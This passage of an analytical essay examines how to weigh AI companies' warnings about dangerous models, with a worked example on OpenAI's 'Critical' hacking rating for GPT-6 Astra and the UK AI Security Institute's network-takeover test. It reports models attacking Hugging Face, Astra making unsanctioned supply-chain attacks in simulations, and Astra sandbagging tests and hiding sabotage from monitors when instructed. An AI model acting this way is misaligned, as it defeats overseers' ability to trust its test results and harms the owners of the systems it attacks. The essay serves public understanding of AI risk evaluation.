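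METR's written right to publish at Anthropic looks stronger than that of the assessors at OpenAI. A delay in publishing can matter a lot when companies replace models every few months. Agreed limits on what an assessor may study can matter even more. An assessor allowed to study only how a model reasons can't report that nobody was watching the test environment, which was part of what went wrong in July.

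METR also appears on both lists. If it reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are both dangerous, the two findings will come from one organisation using one set of methods. Goodfire, which sells tools for looking inside models, is assessing OpenAI but is partly owned by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025.

METR relies mainly on donations and has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. But its donors give because they fear AI, and METR would have less reason to exist if it found that the models were harmless. It may therefore have the same interest in alarm as a company that profits from it. Its record is evidence against a strong bias, however. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, a result that embarrassed the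 companies and did not make AI look frightening.

#### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, but it depends on companies to let it test unreleased models, because no British law requires them to. Some of its staff also come from the same circles as the companies' staff. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The British government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants their investment, which gives it a reason to avoid public alarm.

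The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, under a president who calls the danger a hoax. In 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding suits the interests of a department that promotes American industry, though it may well be correct.

A finding that both institutes reached would be stronger evidence than the same finding from two Berkeley nonprofits with the same donors, because the institutes answer to governments that want different things.

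### What the deniers gain

People who call the warnings false have interests as well. Uljan Sharka, the chief executive of Domyn, told Axios in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were lying. According to *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), Sharka argues that the technology has stopped improving, that laboratories train models to behave alarmingly, and that the talk of doom keeps share prices up and gains them time. VandeHei also notes that Sharka sells a competing product.

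| Speaker | Position | What he may gain from calm |
|---|---|---|
| Uljan Sharka, Domyn | The warnings are a "big lie" | Customers who leave OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Yann LeCun | Says he isn't worried | Fewer rules for his own AI company |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Defends open models against tighter rules | Chip sales, which a slowdown would reduce |
| David Sacks | Blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Higher returns for investors in start-ups |

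Rejecting Sharka's claims because of his business would be the same mistake as rejecting Amodei's because of Anthropic's share sale. But the evidence contradicts Sharka's claims. Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, which is hard to call a plateau. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was also the first to report it. Sharka has a stronger case about what outsiders can't see. The companies answered him by citing private tests and models he has never used, so the public has to take their word for it.

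Huang's interest is the simplest of the four. Almost any agreement to slow AI development would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it would gain if alarm about AI raised Anthropic's value. Huang's public position suggests that he cares more about chip sales.

Sacks would probably blame "doomers" whether or not the danger was real, since start-up investors dislike new rules either way. By the earlier arithmetic, his denial should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. The same is true of a warning that Anthropic would have issued anyway. Listeners would have much better reason to change their minds if Huang announced that AI had become too dangerous to sell chips for, or if METR announced that it could find nothing to worry about.

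## Which rules for reading company warnings work?

When a company says that its new model is dangerous, most readers judge the warning by a simple rule instead of calculating likelihood ratios. Five such rules are common, and each works in some cases and fails in others.

### Dismiss whatever profits the speaker

Newport comes close to this rule. He argues that AI companies that believe their products could do widespread harm should stop at once and use everything they have to stop the other laboratories, while those that don't believe it are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

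Ford would be behaving badly in either case, but that doesn't make the trucks safe. An owner who read the announcement could be furious with Ford, but parking in the garage would still be unwise.

The rule of dismissing a company's claim works when the company would have made it whatever the facts were and offers no other evidence for it. For example, listeners can ignore a chief executive who says his next model will astonish everyone. The rule failed for Claude Mythos, because anyone who dismissed Anthropic's whole announcement also dismissed its claim that the model could exploit software flaws, which later tests supported.

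### Ignore the speaker and judge only the argument

C. S. Lewis defended this rule with his example of the bank balance. The rule works whenever readers can check every step, as with a published proof.

It fails for Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, which gave readers almost nothing to judge except whether Anthropic was honest and competent.

Even readers who can check each result need to consider the speaker, who chose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs 20 tests on a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of looking alarming by luck. The chance that at least one will look alarming is about 88%. If the company publishes only that one, a reader who examines it closely will find nothing wrong with it. She needs to ask who picked it and what they left out.

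### Believe only statements against interest

In 1913 the US Supreme Court refused to let a convicted murderer, Donnelly, rely on another man's confession to the same killing, because the other man had died and couldn't be questioned. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that no statement could be more against a man's interest than a confession of murder. American federal courts now admit such confessions, but in criminal cases they also require other evidence that the confession is true, since people sometimes confess falsely to protect a friend.

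AI companies do sometimes make damaging admissions, and these deserve to be believed quickly. But a listener who follows the rule and believes only these admissions will reject any true warning that is also good for business.

The rule can also make people too trusting, because a statement may only appear to go against the speaker's interests. Philip Morris, for example, asked Congress to regulate cigarettes, but its internal documents show that it expected to benefit.

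### Believe only what outsiders have checked

The motto of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, is *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". This is an excellent rule for deciding what to regard as established but a poor one for deciding when to take precautions, because the harm may occur before anyone has checked the warning.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented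 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen attackers exploiting more flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So the rise may have begun around the time observers were saying they couldn't see one, though the three statements could all be correct if AI-assisted attacks rose and the total didn't. An organisation that waited for the figures before fixing its systems would have been exposed for most of the autumn.

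The attackers used familiar weaknesses, and many relied on cheap open models. Organisations could therefore have protected themselves without believing anything OpenAI or Anthropic said about their best models.

The spread of open-weight models also limits how long anyone can wait for outside tests. AISI estimated that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking in 2025, and it later found a narrower gap. It cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in ability as quickly. But if they do, defenders who wait four months for an outside test will use up much of the time they have.

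A worked example shows how a precaution can make sense even when the warning is probably false. Suppose a hospital can bring forward a security upgrade for $100,000 or wait three months for an outside test. Its security chief thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's warning is right. If it is right, she expects a 5% chance of a $20 million attack during those months, and the upgrade would halve that chance. Waiting then carries an expected loss of $300,000, and the upgrade would save half of it, so she should buy it now. If the only available precaution were to shut down the hospital's network for $1 million, she should wait for the test. (All these figures are invented.)

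How much evidence people should demand depends on what they plan to do with it. A cheap, reversible precaution needs less evidence than a permanent law. But a company could abuse this reasoning by raising alarms often. Ten such alarms a year would cost the hospital $1 million, and after several false ones the security chief should lower her 30% estimate.

### Hold warnings and reassurances to the same standard

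In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It also called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never targeted the surrounding security systems, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 56% of trials.

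Many readers would apply different standards to these two statements. A sceptic might call the warning hype and accept the reassurance, while someone who fears AI might do the opposite. Both would need to explain why OpenAI was honest in one half of the post but not the other.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in effect follows the fairer rule, since it has tested both kinds of claim. On 28 September it reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A *supply-chain attack* tampers with software that other people rely on.) The two results are compatible, because a model can behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another, but AISI's result shows that OpenAI's reassuring one didn't hold everywhere.

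Astra is also a case where the rule fails if people apply it too literally. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, but a model can behave well in any number of trials and still misbehave later. A model that misbehaves in 3% of situations would pass 30 trials in a row about 40% of the time. A reader who asked for one published test of each claim would have accepted both on 1 September, although the test supporting the reassurance was much weaker evidence.

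OpenAI seems to accept this. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests on 9 September, six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Is it enough to disclose an interest?

People can't discount a statement for the speaker's motive unless they know the motive, so a common remedy is to make speakers declare their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) and found that disclosure could leave listeners worse off.

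Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant, who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Half of the advisers who gained from high estimates worked with estimators who knew about that incentive.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
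|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, and they set their estimates about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the final estimates were higher than without disclosure. As a result, the advisers earned more and the estimators earned less.

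The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They also suggested that advisers may feel exaggeration is more acceptable once the listener has had fair warning of the conflict. The researchers found similar effects in further experiments, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Later studies by others suggest that the effect depends on the circumstances:

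- In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that deceptive advice and mistrust were about equally common with and without disclosure.
- Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure did reduce bias when the people receiving the advice could pay to punish the adviser.
- Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), gave advisers the chance to avoid a conflict altogether. Advisers who would have had to disclose it were more likely to do so.
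- Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that people sometimes trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

The pressure to comply probably matters little for someone reading an AI company's blog post at home, but the other problem, discounting too little, is harder to avoid. Readers who learn that a company is about to sell shares still don't know how much to discount its claims, and executives who have disclosed an interest may feel freer to exaggerate.

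The coin experiments involved small sums and advisers with no reputation to protect, whereas AI companies face journalists, rivals and courts. Church and Kuang's result suggests this difference matters. A declaration of interest should help most when outsiders can also check the claim and penalize the company for exaggerating.

### A worked example: the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's rating of Astra is a good case for trying these rules, because outsiders have now tested part of the claim. On 7 August, OpenAI first said, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September OpenAI believed Astra had reached it, and two days later the company released the model. It gave the same rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

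#### What did OpenAI claim?

A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, critical systems in the real world.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

*Hardened* means set up to resist attack. The definition sets no minimum level of hardening, so two honest people could test the same model and disagree about the rating.

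OpenAI separately claimed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Someone can accept the rating and reject this claim, or accept both and still think that no company should decide such a question alone.

#### Who gains if people believe it?

A Critical rating benefits OpenAI by making access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills sound valuable. OpenAI gives vetted defenders this access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security companies that help test AI models may also gain, since fear of AI hacking brings them work.

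But OpenAI would also gain if people didn't believe its warning. The rating obliges it to add safeguards during development as well as after release. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development, and that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, which could annoy paying customers. However, Astra went on sale 27 days after the first warning, so the delay wasn't long. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that was because of the Hugging Face attack.

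Rivals gain if customers think Astra is ordinary. Companies and politicians who oppose new rules gain if voters think so.

#### Would OpenAI have said it anyway?

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" rather than "Critical", so it doesn't give every model the top rating. But its models had just attacked another company, so a rating that was too high would have looked more responsible that August than one that was too low.

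Suppose OpenAI would give the rating to 80% of models that deserved it and 20% of those that didn't. A reader who had put the chance that a model deserved it at 30% should then raise that to about 63%. The 80% and 20% are guesses, but they seem fair for a company with motives both to give the rating and to withhold it.

The claim about safeguards is much less informative. Under its own framework, OpenAI could not have released Astra without concluding that the safeguards were good enough, so once it had decided to release the model, it was going to say they were.

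An admission two days later is more credible than either statement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. It is hard to see what OpenAI would gain by inventing this. The finding also makes reassuringly low test scores less reliable, though not high ones, because a low score might mean that the model wasn't trying.

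#### What could outsiders check?

OpenAI's evidence in September came mostly from its own tests. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in the same browser software. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who should eventually be able to confirm them publicly.

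Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI on a separate assessment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular wrote that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

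That sentence is in some tension with a rating whose definition depends on hardened targets. OpenAI said its experts had seen Astra break through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so perhaps the two companies meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's finding is more credible because the company published it even though it complicates OpenAI's claim and Irregular had a working relationship with OpenAI to protect.

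#### The British test

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the Institute's hardest simulated network so far and imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The Institute spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

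The models began with a connection to the network but no login details for it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and nobody told them how. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
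| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The Institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

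*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several features of the test that made the models' task easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. One built-in Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

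The network was also unusually small, had no real users and, unlike those of most organisations today, didn't rely on cloud services. It is hard to know whether this made it easier or harder to attack than a typical company's, since cloud services can add protection while careless users and forgotten old machines often remove it. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results, and the Institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

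The network had no defenders and a mistake in its set-up, but these limits can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same network and never succeeded. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is therefore well supported. It is unknown how either Astra model would do against a network without the mistake, or one with alert defenders.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are also closer to one result about company networks than to twelve, because every run faced the same network with the same mistake in it. If the runs were independent, they would imply with 95% confidence that the model succeeds against this particular network at least 74% of the time.

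#### What is established, and what isn't

A careful reader can conclude, without having to trust OpenAI, that both Astra models without safeguards can take over a small, fairly well-protected, unmonitored network for a few hundred dollars. This is also good evidence that they meet the second condition in OpenAI's definition, though "hardened" is debatable and the goal was narrow. Meeting either condition is enough for the rating, so it is probably right.

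The Institute's test doesn't establish the first condition, which concerns many critical real-world systems. Irregular's results partly support that condition, but the strongest evidence is still OpenAI's account of what its own experts saw. The Institute also didn't compare Astra with other companies' models, so its results don't support marketing claims that Astra is the best model available for hacking.

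Outsiders still largely have to trust OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI's other safeguards look for misuse and can block it, so the real figure should be lower, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

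The NCSC responded to the test with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency had reviewed the simulated network, so its warning doesn't independently confirm the result. Its advice to reassess defences is still sensible, because the attacks it reported in November used weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed.

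The Institute could answer many of the remaining questions by fixing the mistake in the network, adding defenders, and rerunning the test with and without OpenAI's safeguards. If Astra still succeeded without the safeguards but failed with them, both OpenAI's warning and its reassurance would be much easier to believe.
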